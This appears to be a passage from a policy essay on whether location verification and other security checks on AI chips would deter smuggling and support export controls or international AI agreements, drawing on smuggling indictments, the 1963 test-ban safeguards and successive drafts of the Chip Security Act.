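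Landmark servers are cheap by comparison. IAPS estimated that worldwide coverage would take 100 to 500 of them at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Five hundred servers would cost $12.5 million a year, about a tenth of the BIS enforcement budget for 2026.

So the baseline is poor, but a secret break is harmless only where the government would have let the chips go anyway. Lui's servers are an example, because exporters needed no licence to send them to Malaysia or Singapore. At worst, a broken check on them would have cost some money and steered investigators elsewhere. Where Washington does restrict exports, it has something to lose, and the Action Fund supports the bill partly because it says verification would let American companies export more. Advocates can fairly say that there is little to lose,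 or that the check would open new markets, but the second claim weakens the first, because a broken check could then lead the government to allow exports it would otherwise have blocked.

The alternative to a check is also improving. If Congress pays for 65 officials abroad, a check installed in 2028 will have to beat something better than what its advocates describe.

### What it costs to break a check

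None of the smugglers in these cases is accused of breaking any cryptography. According to the March indictment, the conspirators put thousands of non-working replica servers where the real ones were supposed to be. They set up some in a rented warehouse for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. They later reused some of the replicas to try to pass a Commerce Department inspection, and security cameras filmed two men using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee quotes press reporting that other smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines before inspectors came.

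A timed, signed ping would have defeated these tricks. Neither a replica nor a sticker has the private key needed to sign a challenge. The real chips were in China, so their replies would have arrived too late to prove that they were still in Southeast Asia.

As Dorsey notes, attackers can only delay a signal, but that protects a location check only while the key stays in the chip. Someone who copied the key into a small computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer every ping at local speed while the chip worked in Shenzhen. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute said that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the chip, where it is very small and difficult to remove. According to the article, though, this might not deter a motivated actor with highly specialised tools.

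Smuggling margins give a rough idea of how expensive breaking the check must be to deter smugglers. One of Lui's alleged orders was for 27 servers with H100 chips at about $7.6 million. If each server held eight chips, the usual number, that is about $35,000 a chip. Epoch puts resale prices in China at roughly 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which leaves a gross margin of about $18,000 to $35,000 per chip before shipping, false papers and middlemen's cuts. If extracting a key costs $50,000 of laboratory time per chip, no commercial smuggler will do it.

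The result is different if one discovery defeats every chip. Suppose somebody spends $20 million to find a firmware flaw that lets any chip report a false location. Spread over the 280,000 chips that Epoch estimates smugglers moved in 2025, that is a negligible amount, about $70 per chip. The argument from cost therefore depends on the design, and it works where each chip has its own key and an attacker must open chips one at a time.

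Large conspiracies also involve people who leave evidence or talk. After the 27 servers went to Kuala Lumpur, one of Lui's alleged co-conspirators emailed a Malaysian official to say that all of them had been shipped on to China. But insiders can also make a check easier to break. The Taiwanese case concerns sales, not keys, but its alleged organiser worked for the company whose certificates and servers chip attestation relies on.

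The Chip Security Act does not guarantee that smugglers would face a ping. The blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which lists periodic on-site audits as one of several acceptable mechanisms. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the audits need not be a surprise, so smugglers would have time to prepare, which is a practical worry given the dummy servers.

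The factors that make a break expensive for people who smuggle for profit barely affect a rival state, which has the most to gain from one. If a government wanted 10,000 chips for a military programme, extraction at $50,000 a chip would add $500 million to the cost, which a large state could pay. A small number of its engineers would do the work in a secure laboratory, with no fear of arrest. (Even selling export-controlled chips openly is not a crime in China.)

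How much this matters depends on what the check is for. In export control, a check that stopped every commercial smuggler but no state laboratory would still be worth having, and it would hurt the state too. If the allegations against Lui are true, the Chinese government has been buying chips through an ordinary smuggler with false papers. Such a check would close that route and push the state towards a more expensive one. Some of the blocked demand might move there too. If a state laboratory sold its method to smugglers, the gain would shrink quickly, although each new user would be another person who could expose the method.

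In an agreement between rival states, the check has to stop the other state's laboratory, so one that stops everyone except that laboratory achieves almost nothing. But an official who has watched the check catch smugglers for years may trust it more.

### Not knowing whether it has been caught

If no inspectors come after a cheat sends a false report, the cheat can't tell whether officials believed the report or noticed something odd and started watching. Officials can add to this doubt by keeping their alarm thresholds secret and inspecting some sites that don't look suspicious. AI Frontiers makes a version of this argument, saying that even an insecure check raises would-be smugglers' risk of getting caught.

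Doubt deters smugglers only if they are likely enough to be caught and the penalty is severe enough. Epoch's median assumption is that about a quarter of diversion already comes to light, yet smuggling grew from 2024 to 2025. The penalty is not trivial, since Lui faces up to 20 years in prison. The growth suggests that a vague fear of discovery is not enough, but it does not prove that detection fails to deter, because the 25% is an assumption and a tighter ban on one type of chip made smuggling more attractive in 2025. Kessler told Congress that before the present administration too many businesses treated export controls as a cost of doing business.

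Detection, as Epoch uses the term, also often comes after the chips are gone. A ping could raise the alarm within days, which might deter more than a prosecution two years later. But someone has to act on the alarm, and BIS has only 25 enforcement officials abroad.

A state has much less reason to doubt that its forged replies work. It can buy chips legally through a front company, enrol them in a commercial location service and see whether the replies produce the expected result on the customer's screen. It could do this hundreds of times before using the forgeries on a chip that mattered. If an official kept the thresholds secret, these tests would be less reliable, though not worthless.

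The penalty is also weaker. No Chinese official would go to an American prison for forging a ping, and the likely response is tighter export controls, which China largely faces already. The penalty might be much greater under an agreement to limit AI, because the other side could walk away and resume development. But the rival that broke the check knows that its real chance of being caught has fallen, perhaps below the roughly 32% needed for deterrence in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

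A state that has secretly broken the check still faces the possibility that the other side has noticed and is pretending otherwise. It can't rule this out by testing its forgery, because a defector, an intercepted message or a satellite picture of an undeclared data centre could reveal the cheating. This doubt may well deter, but it comes from those sources rather than the check, and it lasts only as long as governments keep paying for them.

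### How long a break stays secret

If most breaks surfaced within months, the state's advantage would be brief. The best-known evidence on how long secret flaws last comes from software. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, covers more than 200 software flaws, most of them unknown to the software's makers. A private group had found the flaws and written working attacks for them between 2002 and 2016. On average, a flaw and its attack stayed secret for 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter became public within 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found only about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile.

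These figures count against expecting breaks to come to light on their own. In the earlier decision model, a check was better than none only if it worked for about three and a half years for every year it was secretly broken. A break lasting 6.9 years would have to follow about 24 years of sound operation, far longer than any AI chip stays in use.

The RAND figures apply best to a location check that runs in firmware, which is software the maker can repair once somebody reports the flaw. They need more care when applied to the chip itself. Finding physical weaknesses takes a laboratory and expensive chips to destroy, so fewer people can look for them, and a hardware break might stay secret for longer. Meltdown, a design flaw that researchers disclosed in January 2018, affected almost all Intel processors made since 1995, but no one reported it for more than 20 years, until three teams found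 it independently. Operating system updates largely contained Meltdown, but no update can help a chip whose key an attacker can read out of the silicon. A break of that kind would leave the check openly broken until owners replaced their chips.

A broken check may also be discovered sooner than Ablon and Bogart's figures suggest. They measured how long a flaw stayed unknown, but a government can learn that a check has failed without identifying the flaw if it finds a chip somewhere other than its reported location. Epoch drew on journalists who had interviewed dealers and seen photographs of smuggled chips in China. An official who matched a serial number in such a photograph to a ping placing the chip in Malaysia would know at once that something was wrong. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, relaying Bloomberg, reports two more clues. Operators in western China were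 building dozens of data centres that could house 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors, and the Thai company that bought the Super Micro servers allegedly lacked the data-centre space to run them. Nvidia disputes that the second was a warning sign, calling a startup's growth plan in a friendly country an opportunity.

The smuggling cases suggest how long a deception lasts when it involves many people and an open market. Lui's alleged shipments ran from 2023 to 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, and prosecutors charged him in October 2026, about two years after they ended. The indictment over the Super Micro servers came less than a year after the largest known shipments. Charges lag behind discovery, and Epoch notes a long gap between when BIS stopped shipments to the buyer in the Super Micro case and when the public heard of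 it. But these are only the schemes that were caught. If outsiders notice about a quarter of diversion, the typical scheme has lasted longer or has never come to light.

If a break lasted two years, the decision model would require about seven years of sound operation for the check to be better than none, which is demanding but conceivable. The advocates' argument is strongest for breaks of about this length, which are more likely in export control, where hundreds of thousands of chips pass through dealers who advertise. If a state broke a check to hide one training run in a sealed military data centre, there would be no dealers to lead officials to the break. They would have to find the building, the electricity supply or a person willing to talk, and the RAND figures would be more realistic.

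AI systems that search for flaws may have made those figures out of date. In July 2025 Google said that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about. Big Sleep found it before the attackers could make much use of it. As such tools improve, a firmware flaw is less likely to survive for seven years, particularly if the maker, which has the source code, uses them before each release.

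Rivals can use the same AI tools to find flaws. The share of time that a check spends secretly broken is roughly the number of breaks per year multiplied by their average length in years. If AI doubled the rate at which rivals found flaws and halved the time before someone exposed each one, that share would not change. Chipmakers could gain an advantage by searching their own code before anyone else sees it, but governments would need some way to confirm that they had. Tools that read code help less against an attacker who opens a chip and copies its key, since there may be no faulty code to find.

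## The case that the danger lies in how much is staked on the check

People who argue for and against flawed checks disagree about how often a rival will secretly break one and how long the break will last. On a third view, those facts can't settle whether a check is worth having, because that also depends on what the government gave up because it trusted the check. An official who cancels a visit to one warehouse because of a false "all clear" loses little, but one who approves the sale of 100,000 chips or supports a halt to the country's own AI training could lose a great deal. People who hold this view want reliance on a check to grow only as fast as the tested evidence that it works.

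The decision model assumed that relaxing towards a cheating rival costs the government 90. Suppose everything else stays the same (a 30% chance of cheating, and a check that catches 95% of it while it works) and only that loss changes:

| Loss from relaxing towards a cheat | Break-even chance of a secret break | Average payoff if that chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44% | +3.4 |
| 90 | 22% | +0.5 |
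| 200 | 7% | −7.4 |
| 400 | 1% | −21.8 |

With the same check, a government does well in the top row and badly in the bottom one. If the loss is below about 23, it would relax with no check at all. A *hedge* is a precaution that a government deliberately keeps up to reduce the loss if the check fails. If a government facing a loss of 200 could cut it to 50 by continuing inspections, relying on the check would yield +3.4 instead of −7.4. The hedge would be worth having as long as it cost less than 3.4 per occasion. If it cost more, the government would do better to keep restricting.

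### Staged reliance

CNAS applies this idea to chips by proposing that governments rely on on-chip mechanisms first in minimally adversarial settings, then in covertly and finally in openly adversarial ones. The first step would be a firmware update that puts an early form of operating licence on chips already bound for places where diversion is likely. Washington would have allowed those exports anyway, so none of them would depend on the licence working. Tamper-evident chips, backed by occasional inspections, would come next. Fully tamper-proof chips would follow, making inspections less important. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department would grant export licences for each destination according to the device's security features. A cybersecurity agency in the Department of Homeland Security would run bug bounties and red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses.

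Ansari reaches a similar scheme from the engineering side. Current Nvidia chips already count the operations they perform. These counters are weak against a determined owner because they were built for debugging and firmware can access them. They might still be enough for domestic regulation of cloud companies that cooperate. For higher assurance, Ansari would use a separate processor in a sealed enclosure.

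Negotiators can also stake less on the check by asking less of an agreement. In Daley's example, the United States and China would only have to declare training runs above a set size and let each other monitor them. He calls this kind of warning a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities. A deceived state would lose its warning, but it would not have stopped its own development in the meantime.

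Staging depends on evidence that a check would survive in the next, harder setting. Years of catching smugglers don't provide that evidence, but many deliberate attacks by capable teams do. Suppose that independent teams, each as good as the rival's laboratory, try to break a check and all fail. It takes 13 such failures to be 95% confident that a team of that quality has less than a 22% chance of success. It takes 49 to be equally confident that the chance is below 6%, which is about the highest acceptable chance in the decision model when the rival cheats half the time. Even more failures are needed if the rival can try repeatedly.

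Public testing of AI chips falls far short of this. For *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts, including hardware security researchers who said chip companies rarely hire leading laboratories to attack their products. Bounties for even critical hardware flaws seldom exceed $100,000, and Nvidia said it had no bounty programme. The paper recommends pilot programmes first, then world-class red-teaming, perhaps by intelligence agencies, and only then mass manufacture.

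One of CNAS's own recommendations works against staging. To get chip companies to fund the research, CNAS suggests that the Commerce Department promise them future access to export markets, possibly including easier licensing for lower-risk customers in China, if they build in a specified set of security features. Companies would get this access for installing the features, whether or not anyone had shown that the features withstand attack. The department could instead make the promise depend on the results of red-team tests, but companies would then probably invest less.

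Governments that wait for evidence may also lose the chance to put checks into all leading chips. Ansari argues that they can do this only while a few companies in a few countries make those chips, and that this window may close in about the time the research and rollout would take. CNAS proposes installing the features early and leaving them unused until governments need them. Governments could then install a check without yet relying on it, but the design would also be fixed early. Makers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

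### Layers that fail separately

Another way to limit the damage is to avoid staking everything on one check. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

- security features built into the AI chips
- network taps, which record the data passing between chips
- analog sensors, which measure things like power draw
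- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer has to establish four things: that declared computing was what the developer said it was, that it obeyed the rules, that declared data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A rational cheat will target whichever of these is least well covered, so a regime is about as strong as its coverage of that one. For example, having five ways of examining known data centres would not help anyone find a hidden one.

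The value of extra layers depends on whether they fail together. In this invented example, each layer has a 25% chance of being secretly broken, so one layer alone exceeds the decision model's 22% limit. In the middle column, 10 of those 25 percentage points come from a common cause that breaks every layer at once.

| Number of layers | Chance that all are broken, if they fail independently | If 10 points have a common cause | If they always fail together |
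|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 6% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 10.4% | 25% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 10% | 25% |

When the layers share a common cause of failure, a second layer helps a good deal, but later ones add almost nothing. A government whose rival cheats half the time needs a figure near 6%, which it could never reach in the middle column by adding layers.

Common causes of failure are easy to find. A location ping and a software attestation both depend on the private key in the same chip, so anyone who copies the key can forge both. Baker and colleagues point out that their technical mechanisms face many of the same security problems and suggest that shared solutions might work. A shared, open-source security component would cost less and attract more scrutiny than six separate ones, but a flaw in it would affect every layer that used it.

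The three layers that rely on people all work less well against a state that confines the cheating to a small, vetted and closely watched group. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues expect that automation could reduce the number of people such projects need. But people can make the technical layers harder to break, because a state that wants to alter a chip's design or tamper with thousands of devices needs engineers and factory staff to do it, and any of them might talk.

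Rival states would need to be especially careful about sharing suppliers. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a design, not yet built, with "no single chain of trust". Simple network taps from separate supply chains would each compute a fingerprint of the same data, and the parties would compare the results. Neither side would trust a processor it had not made itself, even after inspecting it, and cameras or guards would watch the equipment. A cheat could rehearse an attack in secret on a copy of the system, but in the real one it would have to defeat every layer at once, every time, while keeping the monitors' output plausible. The target cost is under 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally under 1%.

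More layers also mean more false alarms. If each of six layers independently had a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an innocent party, at least one would do so in more than a quarter of cases. The draft's author worries that cheats will be less afraid if they can pass off discrepancies as malfunctions, and that the agreement will collapse if the parties treat every bug as a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses, starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, then a temporary shutdown or partial penalties.

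### Sampling and rival-made parts

Ansari argues for chips that show evidence of tampering over chips that are tamper-proof, with inspection as the hedge. Inspectors need only a small random sample. If a state has tampered with 1 chip in 200, a sample of 600 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip, and that figure is nearly the same whether the state owns 100,000 chips or a million. The hard parts are getting a complete list of the chips to choose from, getting permission to open the chosen ones, and recognising the marks of tampering.

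Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, who also model whether agreements built on such devices would be stable, go further into how rivals might trust the hardware. They would have inspectors sample finished devices before anyone used them. With a sampling rate *p* and *n* bad devices, the chance of picking at least one bad device is

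$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Testing 1 device in 1,000 gives a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 bad devices. The chance rises to 95% for 3,000 bad devices and falls to about 10% for 100. If the tests recognise a bad device only half the time, the chance for 1,000 bad devices drops from 63% to 39%.

Sampling therefore works against large-scale cheating, such as secretly training a big model on doctored chips, but does little against small-scale cheating. Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model might take only one compromised device. Sampling also finds only devices that depart from the approved design. If the design is flawed, every device has the flaw, and each one inspectors take apart will match the design.

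Aarne and Petrie suggest guarding against a planted flaw by having rival blocs each supply some of the parts. Everything would pass through two security processors, one made by each bloc to the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would be useless unless the other had it too. Countries in neither bloc could trust the device as long as they believed the two blocs were not colluding. The comparison would have to happen inside an enclosure that both sides trusted, perhaps several nested enclosures made by different blocs. Aarne and Petrie think that raising the cost of security from, say, 5% to 10% of the price of the AI chip would not make the scheme unworkable. Either bloc might also be able to stop the other's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer, a drawback that Aarne and Petrie do not discuss.

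Aarne and Petrie also expect participating states to keep spying, probably by having their intelligence agencies watch for AI researchers whose behaviour suddenly changes, unexplained buildings on satellite images, and companies that look like fronts. There is a precedent in nuclear inspection, where, according to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies. But Aarne and Petrie are making a prediction, and only evidence can show whether trusting a check leads states to look less.

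### The safeguards of 1963

The United States faced a similar choice over the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. The *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, from August 1963, gives the conditions on which the Joint Chiefs of Staff would accept the treaty.

The Chiefs assumed that the Soviet Union would test in secret whenever it was reasonably safe. They would accept the treaty only if successful cheating could not seriously affect the military balance. They judged that secret progress would be "a relatively minor factor". The United States was clearly ahead in its ability to wage strategic nuclear war, secret tests in the atmosphere or under water ran a fairly high risk of detection, and tests in space would be difficult and costly. The Chiefs also wanted an easy exit,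 and the treaty let a party withdraw on 90 days' notice. If the treaty fell short on the military side, they wanted other advantages to make up for it, and they saw these in a possible split between the Soviet Union and China and in slowing the spread of nuclear weapons.

They attached four safeguards:

1. an aggressive and continuing programme of underground tests
2. modern nuclear laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
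3. the facilities to resume atmospheric tests promptly
4. better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work

Their most serious reservation was that "a euphoria in the West" would make their own side less vigilant and less willing to keep paying for defence.

Underground testing increased after the treaty was signed, according to Gerber's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2023). The National Security Archive says underground tests became "a routine event". It considers this a drawback of the treaty, because the tests helped the superpowers go on developing weapons.

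The laboratories survived, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for more money for them. The Chiefs reported regularly on whether the government was keeping up the safeguards. Their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980) records that the fifteenth report, covering July 1975 to September 1976, rated support for both underground testing and the laboratories only "marginally adequate".

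Readiness to resume atmospheric tests declined the most. A plan from October 1968 scheduled the first tests for two months after an order to resume. A year later the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department, citing technical reasons as well as tight budgets, cut the programme's funding and accepted a slower response. They put the main facilities, on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, on minimum maintenance. By 1976 President Gerald Ford had dropped the requirement that readiness be "prompt", and the atoll was running down further. The fifteenth report still rated support for this safeguard "adequate". The Chiefs may have been measuring it against the lower requirement.

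The outcome for detection is less clear, because censors blacked out the report's next finding in the declassified copy. The report said that if a ban on all tests came into force, the United States would need to improve its detection system more than it already planned to.

### Whether hedges last

The obvious objection to the third view is that hedges cost money every year and appear to produce nothing while the check seems to work. A finance ministry that sees a thousand clean reports will ask why it still pays for inspectors, though a secretly broken check would produce the same reports.

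The history of the test ban supports this objection only in part. The safeguard that existed purely as a backup, readiness to test in the atmosphere, shrank most. The weapons laboratories and the armed services were eager for underground tests whether or not the Soviet Union cheated. The informal pause in testing that the two superpowers observed from 1958 to 1961 fits this explanation. *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a text on the 1963 agreement, cites testimony that American laboratories stayed highly efficient during the pause and even added staff. The Soviet Union ended the pause after long preparation, and the United States began testing again within weeks. Four safeguards and one pause are a small sample, and the decision to reduce readiness may have been right, since the Soviet Union never went back to atmospheric testing.

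If the explanation is correct, hedges that also serve another purpose should last longer than hedges that exist only in case a check fails. Intelligence agencies would watch Chinese AI laboratories even if every chip reported its location perfectly, but export control officers who only confirm the locations that chips report would be much easier to cut. A government could protect the second kind of hedge by writing it into law or by requiring regular reports on its condition, like those the Joint Chiefs provided. Those reports did not prevent the decline in readiness, but they did leave a record of what the government was funding.

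Hedging would also be harder under an AI agreement than it was under the test ban. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground testing, the most useful alternative, but a pause in AI training would ban the activity that a cautious state would want to continue. That state could keep its researchers together and its data centres ready to restart, but a rival would see those preparations and might reasonably take them for a plan to break out. Each side would then hedge more in response to the other's hedging.

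### Who decides that a check is adequate

The rule that people should rely on a check only as much as its test results justify works only if someone can say how reliable the check is and how reliable it needs to be. Daley argues that politics decides how much doubt to accept, a point he takes from arms control scholar Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. If he is right, no expert can settle how reliable a check needs to be.

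By January 1978, an American government working group planning for a ban on all nuclear tests had settled on 20 seismic stations to detect underground explosions. A Pentagon paper called the number "probably safe for negotiating purposes" but found no authoritative technical analysis to support it. In June the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the network then under discussion would make the ban "essentially unverifiable". Five days later they accepted it as the majority view, noting that they had been overruled on verification.

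The Chiefs were not neutral judges either, as they wanted to keep testing. They preferred a treaty that would ban only tests large enough to be adequately verified. Such a treaty would have followed the third view by staking no more on the check than it could support, and it would also have protected their testing programme.

Daley thinks AI could make such disputes worse through a feedback loop. A state that fears espionage restricts what monitors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents use the doubt to demand a higher standard of verification, and meeting it requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of espionage. AI tools that help monitors detect cheating also help them infer secrets from innocent data, so a technically better check can make an agreement harder to reach.

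Under staged reliance, opponents of the trade or treaty can always call for one more round of testing, and Daley warns of "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". Supporters can also declare the testing finished too early. Daley proposes settling the terms of the tests before positions harden, with attack scenarios agreed in advance, disclosed funding, independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. For sensitive work, a panel that both sides trust would keep the methods secret and release the conclusions.

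The Group of Scientific Experts offers a precedent. Over two decades, it developed and tested ideas that negotiators later built into the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants much shorter cycles for AI, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises, and tests that also measure how quickly a system gives warning. A check that reliably detects a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished the model and copied it would score well on detection. But a government that had staked a pause on that check would find out too late.

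## Whether export controls loosen because chips can be checked

In export control, a government relies on a check most when it lets more chips leave the country because of it. Several American proposals explicitly offer looser controls in return for chips that can be checked, but it is much less clear whether the US government has ever loosened a rule for that reason.

### Offers to exchange access for security

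CNAS uses the term "advance export market commitments" for promising chip companies export markets in return for security features. The idea resembles governments' promises to buy a vaccine before anyone has developed it. BIS has reviewed most applications to sell controlled chips to China with a *presumption of denial*, meaning officials refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. CNAS suggested softening that presumption for lower-risk customers.

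A quota can serve the same purpose. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that capped how many advanced chips most countries could import, with larger allowances for companies that met security standards at their data centres. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. A larger quota for high-security chips would apply the same idea to the chips themselves.

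The Chip Security Act's sponsors have made the offer too. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, leads the bill in the House. His August 2025 draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), included a "sense of Congress", a nonbinding statement of opinion, that security mechanisms on chips may help to detect smuggling, "thereby allowing for increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more partner countries. The draft also had the Commerce Department develop incentives, including faster licensing, for chip companies to adopt stronger mechanisms.

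A location check fits the offer to partner countries better than the offer to Chinese customers. If a smuggler takes a chip from Malaysia to China, the distance is long enough that slower replies can reveal the move. But if an approved company in Beijing passes a chip to a military laboratory across the city, the timing of the chip's replies will hardly change. Looser sales to China would need some other check, such as attestation of what the chip is running, which Ansari rates as still needing research.

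Many of the bill's supporters don't mention looser controls. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), which the advocacy group published the day before a committee vote in March, describes the bill purely as a way to enforce existing rules. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), mostly does the same. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said that if the United States is going to export advanced AI chips, it needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military. An official could take that as a reason to hold back exports until that confidence exists, or to approve them once a check seems to provide it.

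### How the Chip Security Act changed

Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025. Two months later, Transformer reported, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification for advanced chips. The bill's wording has changed a good deal since then. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July 2025, shows changes to the original. The latest full text is in Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a June 2026 proposal to add the bill to the House's annual defence bill.

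| Version | What an exported chip would need | What the text offered on looser controls |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced, May 2025 | A mechanism that carries out location verification, within 180 days | Congress's opinion that such mechanisms allow more flexibility and larger shipments |
| Draft, July 2025 | The same, within one year | The same opinion, plus possible faster licensing for chips with enhanced mechanisms |
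| Draft, August 2025 | A mechanism that permits location verification, within one year | The same opinion and the same incentive |
| Amendment, June 2026 | A mechanism that can show whether the chip has been illegally diverted, within one year | No opinion and no faster licensing, but earlier recommendations on flexibility |

The requirement became lighter. The July draft added a list of acceptable mechanisms that included on-site audits and written certifications from American companies. It also dropped two subjects that the original would have had officials study: ways to verify what a chip is being used for, and ways to change how smuggled chips work. By June 2026 the words "location verification" had gone from the main requirement. A ping is still on the list of mechanisms, alongside audits and periodic company statements that all the chips are accounted for. (The text calls these statements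 "attestations", though no chip signs anything.)

FDD Action told members of Congress in March that the bill would require location verification on advanced chips before export. The committee's version, as Rehman quotes it, already accepted periodic audits instead. So even an informed reader could believe that chips' locations were being checked electronically when a company was only submitting a form.

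The June 2026 text discusses looser controls in a milder tone than the 2025 drafts, but it would have Commerce consider them sooner. The August 2025 draft would have had Commerce report after two years on whether to relax controls, and only for chips with enhanced mechanisms. The June text would give Commerce 210 days to send Congress a report that includes any recommendations for allowing chips with ordinary mechanisms into more countries. The final rule setting out those mechanisms would not be due until a year after enactment, and an estimate of what it would cost to defeat them on a large scale would not be due for two years.

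Officials could therefore recommend looser controls about 17 months before they had to say how cheaply somebody could break the check. This reverses the staged reliance that CNAS proposes. But Commerce doesn't have to recommend anything, and a recommendation wouldn't change any rule by itself. BIS could also relax its own rules without this law.

The definitions make this more worrying because the text counts an audit as a chip security mechanism, so a recommendation for flexibility could rest on audits alone. According to the March indictment, smugglers prepared for one audit with thousands of replica servers. Officials are also not to read the text as mandating any location check that needs physical changes to hardware, so the pings it could require would come from software or firmware. Ansari considers such pings achievable soon but does not expect them to resist a state that has physical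 possession of the chip.

Another provision would let Commerce require companies to report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, including when there are signs of tampering. This would catch openly broken checks but not forged replies, which appear to confirm the chip's location. Commerce could also keep a register of every covered chip's location and user, but a chip whose replies are forged would still be listed at its approved address.

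### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a press item on the senator's website, reported that senior senators would add it and two other bills to their defence bill. The other two were the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which presses allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. By November the Senate's version of the defence bill contained all three, and the Trump administration had commented on them without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

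On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed. Eastland, who reported the approval, wrote that negotiators had made minimal changes to the bills and that leaders expected to release the final defence package within days. As of 4 December Congress had neither published the final text nor voted on it. Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century, so this one has a good chance of passing.

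Eastland's summary of the final Chip Security Act mentions "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the lighter requirement survived. Inventory monitoring need not involve any report from a chip. The text is not out yet, so it is unclear whether the June provisions on export flexibility also survived.

Bill Foster, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor in the House, already wants something stricter. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the Act would let officials locate a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster plans to propose next year that each advanced processor must verify an operating licence before going online. A government that believed it could disable any stolen chip would have a stronger reason to allow more sales, but would lose more if a rival had secretly defeated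 the disabling mechanism.

### Loosening without a check, and a check without loosening

The largest recent loosening of American chip controls did not depend on a check. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that this followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In January 2026 a BIS rule moved applications for chips of this class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

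The rule required exporters to certify that American customers would not face a shortage, and Chinese buyers to screen who used the chips. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to confirm the chips' performance before export. No condition required the chips to report anything after they arrived.

Nvidia had built its location software by that same December, but the timing is weak evidence of a connection, because the software was to appear first on Blackwell chips, a newer generation that China could not buy. Officials would also have learned little from location reports on H200s that they had approved for use in China.

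By 11 May 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records cited by Lau and colleagues. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100. If most of the approved chips were about that fast, the licences covered more computing power than Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China.

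The January rule granted the easier review that CNAS had meant as a reward for chip security without requiring that security in return, so companies have less reason to provide it. The rule also suggests that commercial pressure can loosen controls even without a check. If so, part of the loosening that people might blame on a trusted check would have happened anyway and belongs in the baseline.

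In late 2026, limits on chip sales abroad tightened even as tracking expanded. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would make some overseas AI cloud companies use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, so that the Commerce Department could audit where their chips were. In the same announcement, it limited the types and quantities of chips it would sell abroad, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Fleet Intelligence then covered just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, fewer than Epoch thinks smugglers moved in 2025 alone.

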